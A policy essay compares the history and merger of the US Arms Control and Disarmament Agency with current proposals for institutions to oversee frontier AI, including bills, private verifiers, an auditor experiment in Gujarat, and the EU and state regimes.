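The State Department Office of Inspector General's *The Bureau of Arms Control* (2004) described the arms control bureau's mission as in many ways "withering", while the nonproliferation bureau was overworked and the verification bureau wanted a say on everything. At a 2004 meeting to prepare a review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Bolton, three assistant secretaries and an ambassador all spoke for the United States, and foreign delegations had to guess whose position counted. The inspectors praised the staff but blamed the structure. They recommended merging arms control with nonproliferation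 and making the verification bureau a smaller, specialised office.

The Arms Control Association's *Reorganization Run Amok* blames Bolton instead. On this account, he could have settled who did what, but he encouraged the other two bureaus to intrude on the nonproliferation bureau, which sometimes disagreed with him. Holum likewise called the problems "self-inflicted wounds". Both explanations have some merit. Bolton could have stopped the quarrels, but the department had also never written the bureaus' responsibilities into its Foreign Affairs Manual, and it still hadn't in July 2009.

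Colin Powell approved the merger of the two bureaus shortly before he left office, and Condoleezza Rice announced it in July 2005. She did not follow the inspectors' advice to shrink the verification bureau. It gained staff because members of Congress accepted the plan only if some arms control offices moved there.

The best outside evidence on the result comes from the Government Accountability Office, or GAO. In GAO's *State Department* (2009), the auditors compared staffing before and after and found that the department couldn't demonstrate that it had met all of its own objectives:

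- Rice's plan promised less top-heavy management. The number of senior executives fell from 27 to 20, but the wider group of higher-ranking staff grew from 91 to 100.
- The department combined 30 offices and functions into 26, while total staff barely changed, from 440 to 434.
- Some offices still had too much work and others too little.
- The department followed only one of GAO's eight recommended practices for a merger reasonably well, and ignored five.

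As an example of greater efficiency, one senior official told the auditors that one office with four people now worked on strategic arms limitation talks with Russia, where three offices with 22 people had before. That could have been sensible with few talks under way, but it left a later President with a very small team to build on. The audit is also limited as evidence about ACDA, because GAO examined the 2005 reorganisation rather than the 1999 closure, and assessed management rather than influence on policy.

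President Obama's administration restored part of what Rice had removed. In 2010 the verification bureau became the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance, so arms control again had a bureau named for it. Holum was not satisfied, because the same assistant secretary now negotiated treaties and judged whether the other side was complying. A negotiator who wants a deal may be too ready to believe that inspectors can verify it.

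In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio proposed another merger, combining the Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability with the nonproliferation bureau. He also planned to put the under secretary in charge of counterterrorism, international law enforcement and a new Bureau of Emerging Threats, which would build on earlier work on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology. The combined Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation was operating by early 2026 under a single assistant secretary. The under secretary's post survives, but the separate bureaus that Holum negotiated for arms control, nonproliferation and verification no longer exist.

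Schwartz and Wier (2025), in *One Beneficial Idea in the Trump Administration's Plans*, supported most of this. Both had worked on nonproliferation at the State Department, and they thought a larger portfolio would give the under secretary more influence there. In the 2024 fiscal year the under secretary had the smallest personal staff of any comparable official, and the next smallest was almost 50 per cent larger. They cared more about funding and staff than about whether one bureau or two did the work. That concern was reasonable, since the department dismissed more than 1,300 employees in July 2025.

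### Why arms control lost influence

The order of events is a better guide to how much the merger mattered than the views of Graham, Holum and Rust. All three believed that the country lost something when ACDA closed, but they had given much of their careers to the agency.

ACDA was already in decline when the inspector general and the Stimson Center reviewed it in 1992, so the merger cannot have started the trend. The end of the Cold War explains some of the decline, because it reduced demand for long negotiations over missiles. The 2004 inspectors noted that new treaties were becoming less useful as a diplomatic tool, but they also found the nonproliferation staff overworked. Demand for ACDA's expertise had partly moved from limiting a rival's arsenal to stopping the spread of weapons.

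Treaty-making also continued after the Cold War ended. Governments made the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent in 1995 and finished negotiating a comprehensive test ban in 1996, and ACDA contributed heavily to both. The Senate rejected the test ban in October 1999, six months after ACDA closed. The main obstacle was Republican opposition, which an independent director would have had trouble overcoming.

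The sharpest change in policy came in 2001, when Bush withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences and rejected a draft agreement on inspections for biological weapons. The three bureaus created after ACDA's closure were still in place then. Rice merged two of them only in 2005, so that merger cannot explain the change in policy and looks much more like a consequence of it.

Obama's first term is the strongest evidence that a unit inside the State Department can negotiate an arms control agreement when the President wants one. Rose Gottemoeller, an assistant secretary of state, led the negotiation of New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, and the Senate approved it in 2010. Graham had warned that without a separate agency a later administration might find it very difficult to revive an independent voice for arms control. Obama revived the negotiations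 without such an agency, but Gottemoeller was carrying out a policy her superiors already favoured, so this fell short of the independent voice Graham wanted.

The merger did more damage when the Secretary of State disagreed with the arms controllers. Between 2005 and 2007 the United States negotiated a nuclear cooperation agreement with India, which had nuclear weapons and had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. State's nonproliferation experts argued that the deal would undermine the treaty. They lost inside the department and could not take the argument further. Holum concedes that the agreement would almost certainly have gone ahead with a separate arms control agency, but he thinks such an agency might have won better terms, such as an Indian commitment to eliminate its weapons eventually.

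Schwartz and Wier, who are not known to be ACDA veterans, describe the same problem in later administrations. They say the department puts the interests of particular countries and regions ahead of subjects such as nonproliferation, and that Presidents of both parties have used special envoys to bypass the under secretary. In their example, which also concerns India, the Biden administration in its last days removed three Indian nuclear organisations from a list that restricts American exports. A stronger under secretary might have prevented it.

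The cases suggest that Presidents had the largest effect on whether the United States pursued agreements, and that the merger had a narrower effect. The merger made it easier for a Secretary to settle a disagreement before the President heard the losing side. It may also have reduced the number of experts over time, because senior posts increasingly went to diplomats on rotation. A separate ACDA would not have protected arms control under Bush, who could have appointed Bolton to run it. Schwartz and Wier add that Russia and China have shown little interest in serious negotiation, which no American reorganisation can fix. New START expired in February 2026.

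### How long agencies live

Whether ACDA's 38 years was a long life depends on how long government agencies usually last. "Are Government Organizations Immortal?" (1976), by the political scientist Herbert Kaufman, found that of 175 federal organisations that existed in 1923, 148 still existed 50 years later. His method left out any organisation created after 1923 and closed before 1973, so it overstated how durable agencies are.

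David Lewis corrected for this in "The Politics of Agency Termination" (2002) by following agencies created between 1946 and 1997, about 62 per cent of which had been terminated by 1997. He found that an agency was more likely to be terminated when political opponents of its creators came to power. ACDA's last years fit that pattern well, since a Democratic President and Congress had created it and it lost its protection after Republicans won Congress in 1994.

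In later work, Lewis found that agencies more insulated from the President tended to last longer. Insulation plausibly helps an agency survive, because a President who can't easily control an agency can't easily close it. But supporters with enough votes to insulate an agency may also have enough to defend it later, in which case it survives partly because of their support and only partly because of its insulation.

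Insulation from the president would have done little to help ACDA in 1997. A fixed term would have kept Clinton from dismissing Holum, but it would not have stopped Congress from passing a law or Helms from holding up a treaty. Nor would it have filled the four vacant assistant directorships.

An agency's survival is a crude measure. ACDA counts as abolished, although around 200 of its staff moved to the State Department and none of them lost their jobs. In the early 1980s, while the agency still existed, it helped oppose the agreements it was created to pursue.

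### Proposals to bring an agency back

In *Organizing for Arms Control*, Ratz (2013) used case studies and interviews to argue that the merger had weakened both the government's decisions and its technical analysis. Ratz, then a recent Harvard graduate, recommended a new independent agency for weapons of mass destruction. Holum, who quotes the study at length, favoured something between a full revival and the 1999 arrangement. His agency would be independent, with protected funding and its own relations with Congress, but would get administrative support from the State Department or elsewhere. In 2008, Graham also preferred a new agency. Failing that, he wanted Congress to write the terms lost in the merger into law, including the seat at the National Security Council and direct access to the President.

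In 2021, Goodby and Koplow proposed a broader plan, a Cooperative Threat Reduction Agency that would handle nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and possibly cyber operations, weapons in space and AI in autonomous weapons. It might also take over some work from the Pentagon's treaty inspectors and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's nuclear warheads. Koplow had been a special assistant to ACDA's director, and he and Goodby give the old agency most of the credit for several treaties.

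The larger version of this plan would give up much of what they admired in ACDA. They attribute its success partly to a staff of about 200 people with a single mission, and acknowledge that running inspections or weapons programmes would sacrifice some of that. The missions could also conflict, because an agency responsible for keeping warheads reliable would have its own reasons to resist a test ban, as the directors of the weapons laboratories did in 1978.

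Goodby and Koplow suggested that Biden could first appoint a special assistant in the White House, which would not need legislation, and create the agency later, but he did not create it. Holum had already rejected that kind of post as a substitute for an agency, because a small White House office can't direct a department's staff or budget.

Most of these plans would do more to protect the new body from the State Department than from the Senate. Graham asked Congress to confirm only people who supported arms control, but a hostile chairman could ignore that request and block nominees the way Helms did. Congress could reduce the risk by requiring Senate confirmation only for the director and filling the posts below with career officials, so that a single committee could no longer leave all the agency's senior posts vacant.

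## How far the arms control case carries over to AI

Goodby and Koplow's proposed agency might have handled AI, but only in autonomous weapons. ACDA's history can also support a broader argument, that frontier AI in general needs a separate agency. It runs roughly like this:

1. A separate agency gave arms control a voice inside the US government.
2. That voice changed what the government did.
3. The merger with the State Department weakened it.
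4. AI safety is now in much the same position as arms control was in 1961.
5. So AI safety needs a separate agency too.

The record supports fairly well the claim that separation gives an agency a voice. ACDA argued for a non-proliferation treaty that parts of the State Department opposed, and it outlasted presidents who distrusted it. But under Reagan it mostly opposed agreements, so separation guaranteed that the agency would be heard, but not which position it would take.

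The claim that ACDA's voice changed outcomes rests mostly on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But President Johnson made the decisive choice on that treaty, and the main witness for ACDA's importance later worked at the agency. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a possible second case, but the first President Bush wanted that treaty anyway.

A narrower version of the claim about the merger is true. The merger made it easier for a Secretary of State to overrule the arms controllers, as happened over the nuclear agreement with India, but their department still negotiated New START.

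A separate agency therefore didn't guarantee arms control, as the Reagan years show, and wasn't required for it, as New START shows. It may still have made arms control more likely, but we can't tell by how much from one agency's history, because the President, the Senate and the Soviet threat were all changing at the same time.

### Countries without an arms control agency

The argument also assumes that an office inside a department could not have done the job. Other countries provide a test of this assumption, because many kept arms control in their foreign or defence ministries and still joined the same treaties.

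A major treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, began with officials inside Britain's foreign ministry. In 1964 Prime Minister Harold Wilson made Alun Gwynne Jones, a defence journalist, a Foreign Office minister responsible for disarmament, and the ministry soon had a small arms control research unit as well. In 1968 British diplomats proposed that the Geneva disarmament talks deal with biological weapons first, because a ban on chemical weapons looked harder to verify. They presented a draft treaty the following year. The United States and the Soviet Union later settled on a weaker text, without much of the procedure Britain wanted for investigating complaints, and the convention opened for signature in 1972. "Britain and Disarmament" (2012), by John Walker, who worked in the research unit, gives a detailed history.

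The Soviet Union had no separate agency either. Its Foreign Ministry led the delegation to SALT I, but the armed forces kept the facts about Soviet weapons to themselves. In "Cold Dawn" (1973), the journalist John Newhouse reported that a Soviet general, Nikolai Ogarkov, asked an American delegate not to discuss those facts in front of Ogarkov's civilian colleagues. The two sides negotiated largely from American figures for Soviet forces.

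These cases are good evidence that a country can make arms control treaties without a separate agency. They are weaker evidence that ACDA added nothing, because both governments were negotiating with American delegations that ACDA had helped to prepare. Wilson's government also wanted disarmament, so British officials had political support that ACDA had only at times. Soviet diplomats had even more trouble getting information from their military than ACDA had getting it from the Pentagon.

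### What changes when companies build the technology

The premise that AI safety is in the same position as arms control is the weakest of the four. ACDA's opponents were mostly other parts of the government, and they all worked for a President who could end the dispute with an order. An AI body would have some opponents like that, such as a Commerce Department that wants to export American models, but it would also have to judge private companies, which can sue, lobby Congress or withhold information. Separation from other departments would do little to prevent this, so the body would need defences against industry pressure and a legal right to examine models.

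ACDA also had no power to license or fine anybody, so its history is a poor guide to how a separate AI regulator would behave. The break-up of the Atomic Energy Commission is a closer precedent, and its results were mixed. This difference in power affects how single-minded an agency should be. The President could ignore ACDA's advice when it was too cautious, but a licensing agency that was too cautious could keep a useful model off the market, and the developer would have to go to court or to Congress.

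A government that signs a treaty on missiles mostly promises to restrain itself, because it owns the missiles. An AI agreement would have to bind companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best precedent, since it lets international inspectors into private chemical plants. The Senate approved it in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law applying it to American companies until October 1998. The Commerce Department then had to write regulations, and inspections of American plants began only in 2000.

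That law also lets the President refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and it bars inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis. Congress would probably demand similar exceptions for AI models, whose weights are far easier to copy than a chemical plant. Other governments would then want them too.

Treaties are also slow to negotiate and amend. Governments negotiated the chemical weapons treaty for more than a decade, while a model at the frontier today may have open-weight rivals within months. To cover new weapons, members can amend the treaty's lists of chemicals through a simplified procedure, but they didn't add any chemicals until 2019, 22 years after the treaty took effect. An AI agreement that named particular abilities or computing thresholds would need revision far more often, so it would depend more on technical staff who can keep it up to date than on a team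 that can finish a text.

### What researchers conclude about the nuclear analogy

Researchers have compared AI with nuclear technology much more often than with ACDA. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that drew lessons about AI from nuclear history. The works covered the first years of the atomic age, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Hatz does not discuss ACDA, so this research is more useful for judging whether the two technologies are alike than for deciding where an agency should sit.

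The works repeatedly found the same differences between AI and nuclear weapons: AI is software, it develops faster, private companies lead its development, and outsiders have trouble verifying what a model can do. Governments also don't agree about AI's dangers as they did about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Many proposals call for an "IAEA for AI", modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but most analyses stressed the agency's limits as a template. Many researchers argued against copying any single institution.

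Hatz still defends the analogy, because people can use it without copying arms control. They can borrow concepts such as deterrence, identify approaches that are likely to fail, and discuss ambitious proposals more easily. One approach that failed was the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under international control. Boudreaux and colleagues, in one of the reviewed works, attribute the Soviet Union's rejection of the plan to its belief that the plan would preserve America's lead. They infer that rivals will not regard an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's advantage. This lesson holds even if AI is unlike uranium, as long as governments are as suspicious as they were in 1946.

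The defence has limits. Hatz selected works that drew recommendations from a nuclear case, so the review probably overrepresents researchers who find the comparison useful. Statesmen once took international control seriously, which makes it respectable to discuss but is not evidence that it would work.

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND study, gave a more practical test. Nuclear-style international governance may suit AI if three conditions hold:

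- the AI poses serious risks of broad harm
- acquiring and using it takes substantial resources
- it depends on physical assets that governments can monitor and control

Training a new frontier model arguably meets all three, because it takes huge numbers of advanced chips. A model whose weights are already public fails the last two, since anyone can copy it and running it takes far less hardware. Hatz also reviews Sastry and colleagues, who note that releasing weights has no direct nuclear parallel and that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive. Baker, another researcher Hatz reviews, is more hopeful and thinks governments could reduce the verification problem to a size they have handled before if they concentrated on chips and developed the methods in advance.

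People misuse the analogy mostly by treating a nuclear institution as a template. Arguing that AI should have an agency because arms control had ACDA risks the same mistake.

### Who negotiates AI agreements for the United States

An AI body would most resemble ACDA if its job were to negotiate and verify agreements with other countries. It would advise the President and need scientists to tell its negotiators what inspectors could detect. As of December 2026, no American office has this as its main task.

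Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has handled the most important talks, which are with China. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their September summit in Washington to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. In November the public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

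Bessent expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This may be difficult. Ding, another researcher in Hatz's review, studied American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety and found that sharing the more complex technologies required close technical contact and considerable trust, because each side risked exposing secrets. Sharing a test for whether a model can break into a power grid carries the same risk.

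After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. His account, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), gave no method of verification. The norm is sensible, but inspectors would find it very hard to tell from outside whether an officer had made a decision or only approved a machine's choice.

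Bessent has influence with the President, which ACDA's directors often lacked. He also has conflicting responsibilities. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the September talks on AI took place during trade consultations, with Bessent leading the American side. He could offer a tariff concession to win a safety commitment, or give up a safety commitment to protect a trade deal. Graham had a similar fear about diplomats responsible for good relations with a particular country. Nobody has shown that Bessent has made such a bargain, but no official separately responsible for AI safety appears to have the job of objecting if he does.

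The State Department also has a role in AI policy. Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the department's under secretary for economic growth, Jacob Helberg, rejected efforts to build a global framework for governing AI and said governments should see the technology as an opportunity. The department's under secretary for arms control was due to get a bureau for emerging threats, including AI, but the people who know how to test models are mostly at CAISSI and the security agencies.

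### What the UN's call would require

On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with credible independent oversight. Its main elements included shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and help for countries that need it, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The next day he asked the Security Council for common methods to "evaluate and verify risks" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

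The call is short on detail, so the middle column below is an inference about what an American office would have to do.

| Part of the call | Job for the American office | Means available in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Common testing | Agree on tests with other governments and keep them current | CAISSI's small teams, and the security agencies for classified tests |
| Openness about incidents | Collect reports from companies and decide which to share abroad | Required reports in California; mostly voluntary ones at federal level |
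| Independent evaluation | Arrange for outsiders, perhaps foreign ones, to examine American models | Developers' voluntary agreements with CAISSI |
| Shared safety measures | Make American companies follow them | A nonbinding accord with the White House |
| Help for other countries | Pay for training and computing power | New money from Congress |

Negotiators could make progress on common testing without new legislation. On most other issues, they would be promising things that the federal government has no settled power to deliver. A separate agency would have the same problem unless Congress gave it that power.

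The President would also have to want an agreement. On 25 November a UN committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, to approve a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States and the European Union both objected to the draft. The EU has some of the strictest AI rules in the world, so objecting did not necessarily mean opposing regulation.

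A year would be very fast by the standards of arms control, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December. Preparation could shorten the work. The Pentagon's research on detecting explosions, which helped the test ban talks of 1962 and 1963, had begun in 1959 under a different President. Research on verifying an AI agreement would need a similar head start. Somebody in government would have to pay for it, and keep the people who understand it, while the White House still opposes a global framework.

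## Proposed homes for frontier AI authority, compared task by task

Governments need an office to run research on verifying an AI agreement, and to run the other work they have begun on frontier AI. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*), so Congress could still put this work almost anywhere. Members have proposed the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and a new licensing agency, and several bills would have private testers do much of the checking. Meanwhile, the White House has been directing a good deal of the work itself.

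### Bills that would keep the work in the Commerce Department

The most modest proposal would write CAISI into law inside NIST, where it already sits. In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved Representative Jay Obernolte's bill to do this. Roll Call reported that the bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. Obernolte thought this was too little for the centre's work. He offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more money and promised to work with the sponsors on the amount.

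The bill's $20 million would not cover even the bare version of the centre, which IFP priced at $26 million. The bill also only authorises the spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. The bill's more dependable benefit is that a Commerce Secretary could no longer close the centre without going to Congress.

Obernolte also worked with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, on a much larger bill, the Great American AI Act. The 269-page discussion draft from June combined a legal basis for CAISI with twice-yearly audits of the leading developers and a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. Labour unions and consumer advocates objected, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about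 the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

In July Obernolte and Trahan put the frontier provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require risk-management plans, incident reports and independent audits, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By early December Trahan had revised the bill, and Obernolte was no longer formally a sponsor. Two stronger bills appeared that week. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, reported. They differ in who does the testing and what happens before a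 release:

- The SAFE AI Act is a draft by the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models improve.
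- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would do the testing.
- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also rely on those organisations, but would set no binding federal safety standards.

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three. They think its main weakness is that most of it would take effect only after 18 months, although the Secretary could issue emergency halts almost immediately. SAFE would also give the greatest power over AI to a department that promotes American AI exports. Given the June order against Anthropic, the Secretary might well be too harsh on one company and too lenient with another.

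None of these bills is close to becoming law. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that eleven AI bills had left House committees by mid-September but none had reached the floor. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reported that Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating their own safety bill in the Senate. That same month, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found little consensus and a President still opposed to regulation.

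Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will also expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Hashim and colleagues write that Democrats will control the new Congress, which should help Trahan, Beyer and Schiff, though Trump could veto whatever they pass.

### The Energy Department, the White House and a new licensing agency

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025 would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and hand over code, training data or weights on request. A developer that refused could not deploy its model, and would owe at least $1 million for each day it deployed the model anyway. The programme would depend on annual appropriations and would lapse after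 seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The Energy Department's main advantage is its expertise. Its laboratories design nuclear weapons, run some of the world's fastest computers and employ scientists with security clearances that most AI testers lack. Its nuclear security agency began testing Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge in 2024. But in November 2025 Trump gave the department the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI, partly in partnership with developers. The department would therefore be examining companies whose help it wanted. It also inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's role of promoting nuclear energy.

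Directing the work from the White House requires no legislation, so this arrangement has advanced furthest. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that when the administration presented its September accord with AI companies, the vice president praised working with them over regulating them. The June order on testing was also voluntary and gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

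Yet Hashim and colleagues say Schiff's licensing bill would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. Both descriptions are defensible. Ten days after that voluntary order, the Commerce Department used export controls to take Anthropic's best models off the market, and since then developers have had good reason to treat officials' requests as more than voluntary.

An older proposal, which Blumenthal and Hawley published as a one-page framework in September 2023, calls for a standalone, independent oversight body. It would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models and of AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules. The framework did not specify a budget. By 2025, Blumenthal and Hawley had turned to the Energy Department instead. The Supreme Court later ruled out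 commissioners whom the President could not dismiss, but Congress could still create an agency fully separate from other departments.

Licensing raises difficulties whichever agency handles it. The AI Now Institute points out that the FDA is powerful because it controls when a drug may go on sale, and that AI has no equivalent point of control. Legislators would also have to decide who counts as an AI developer, since a retailer such as Walmart builds AI systems for its own use.

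The courts are another obstacle. Judges stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws after *Loper Bright* (2024), and they also expect clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic importance. If a law told an agency to refuse "unsafe" models without defining the term, the agency's first refusal would probably be challenged in court.

A new agency could take on these powers gradually. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a path on which companies first notify the government before a large training run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval. Regulators could also come to authorise each release based on independent tests. Companies that refused to take part would be barred from buying advanced chips in large quantities.

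This order suits a small agency because the agency can learn how developers work before it has to overrule one. The order relies on a model's abilities growing with the computing power used to train it, and Belfield concedes that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms broke that link.

### The case for private verifiers, and the objections

Congress could require developers to undergo third-party verification, or give those who volunteer for it some protection from lawsuits. In one version, which Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark call a "regulatory market", the auditors compete for business.

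Wilf-Townsend begins with two common complaints about government, that it can't pay enough to hire scarce technical staff and that it takes years to write a rule. A private verifier could match a developer's salaries and change its tests within weeks. Congress could also solve the pay problem directly, as it has for the Securities and Exchange Commission.

His main argument is that independent auditors would be better insulated from political pressure than an agency. A Commerce Secretary can quickly send an order to a developer, and a President can quickly dismiss an agency's head, but neither can fire the head of an independent auditor. Officials would still have some influence when they awarded or renewed an auditor's licence, but that might happen only every few years, whereas an agency head can receive instructions every day. Longer licences would make auditors more independent but give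 the public less control over them.

Wilf-Townsend also expects auditors to make the government's own claims easier to check. During the dispute over Fable, the public had to choose between evidence the government wouldn't disclose and the company's defence. An auditor who already knew the model could have told Congress whether the danger was new. Wilf-Townsend would still leave national security reviews to the government and give a federal agency the final say.

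Freedman, in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, divides AI governance more sharply, into measuring what a system can do and deciding what to do about it. He argues that measurement should be as far from politics as possible, while elected and accountable institutions should decide on fines and halts. Freedman runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, so he has a stake in the argument.

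In his design, CAISI would validate tests and provide secure access to models. Accredited verifiers would compete to measure models against thresholds set by Congress or regulators, and would report to CAISI. A verifier that lost its independence would lose its accreditation. Congress, the states and the public could all use the same findings, so an administration that ignored an unwelcome result couldn't stop others from using it.

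This division of labour also helps with a constitutional problem. The private nondelegation doctrine limits how far Congress can hand government power to private bodies, and Wilf-Townsend sees signs that the Supreme Court may revive it. In 2025 the Court allowed a private company to help run a telephone subsidy fund because the Federal Communications Commission kept control of the decisions. Verifiers who only measure would probably be allowed under the same reasoning.

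Measuring and deciding are harder to separate in practice. A tester has to choose how many attempts to give a model, how hard to push it, and how much weight to put on one alarming answer. Any of these choices can determine whether the model passes. Thresholds set by Congress would help, but they won't cover dangerous abilities that nobody had foreseen.

A reader commenting on Freedman's article raised a more practical objection. Commerce acted against Anthropic in June over a single reported jailbreak and would not have waited for verifiers to reach a consensus. The reader asked what would make an administration respect a measurement it disliked. Congress could require the Secretary to obtain a finding from the verifiers and respond in writing, but that rule would work about as well with government testers. The verifiers could also face political pressure indirectly, since the agency that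 accredits them answers to the President.

The more familiar danger is that companies will put pressure on their auditors. Wilf-Townsend mentions the credit-rating agencies, whose high ratings of risky mortgage securities contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. The banks that issued those securities chose and paid the agencies. He also worries about "safetywashing", in which a weak auditor's approval makes a developer look safer than it is. There are perhaps six large developers, so an auditor that loses one as a client loses a sixth of its possible customers.

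Freedman compares verifiers with financial auditors, but companies pay their auditors too. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the auditors.

### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid the auditors

The best evidence on paying auditors comes from factories in western India. The state of Gujarat requires highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measure emissions and report to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment, published in 2013 as "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms". They took 473 plants and left about half under the existing system. For the others they changed the auditors' incentives:

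- Plants could no longer choose their auditors, because the researchers assigned them at random.
- A central pool paid every auditor a fixed fee.
- Other engineers revisited a random sample of the plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the particulate limit, but repeat measurements put the true share at 59 per cent.

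The regulator therefore learned almost nothing from a pass by one of these auditors. Out of 100 plants, 41 complied and auditors passed 93. Even if all 41 compliant plants passed, only 44 per cent of passing plants were compliant, compared with 41 per cent of all plants.

Auditors in the reformed group were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant falsely. Some auditors worked in both groups and reported more honestly in the reformed one, so the change did not depend on finding better people. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up.

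The experiment tested the reforms as a package, so we can't tell how much random assignment would have achieved without the repeat visits. Repeat visits would also be harder to arrange for AI, because two honest teams may get different results from one model by prompting it differently, while a second engineer can put the same instrument in the same chimney. Random assignment also works better with hundreds of plants than with six developers and a few qualified auditors.

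Gujarat's regulator could also shut plants down, which gave owners a reason to clean up once auditors reported truthfully. An AI auditor reporting to an office without such powers could expect developers to respond less. Still, the Gujarat result is a good reason to distrust letting developers choose and pay their own auditors. The White House accord, under which companies are to hire auditors by the end of December, appears to allow this.

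### Offices that already have some of these powers

The EU AI Office is the clearest case of an embedded unit with strong enforcement powers behind it. The European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model, order the developer to reduce a serious risk, and have the model withdrawn. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office does much of the technical work, but the Commission takes the formal decisions.

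The law also created a panel of independent scientists who can send the office a formal alert about a model, so an investigation can start with them rather than with officials. A developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before it releases a general-purpose model. Prabhakar and colleagues add that national authorities help enforce the wider Act, and that this will work only if those authorities coordinate, have enough staff and get the technical standards, which are still unfinished.

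A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have set up a Board of Frontier Models inside a state agency, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Under its successor, SB 53, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which deals with wildfires and earthquakes and houses the state's cybersecurity centre. The office is used to urgent reports at any hour but has little experience of examining AI models. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger. The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, but neither office can stop a release.

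New York put its new office in the Department of Financial Services, which has more experience supervising companies. The department has enforced cybersecurity rules on banks and insurers since 2017, and charges the firms it supervises for the cost. Its staff know how to read confidential documents and question executives, which may be as useful as knowing how a model works. From January, the office will assess large developers and publish annual reports. The legislature's original bill would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version without that rule.

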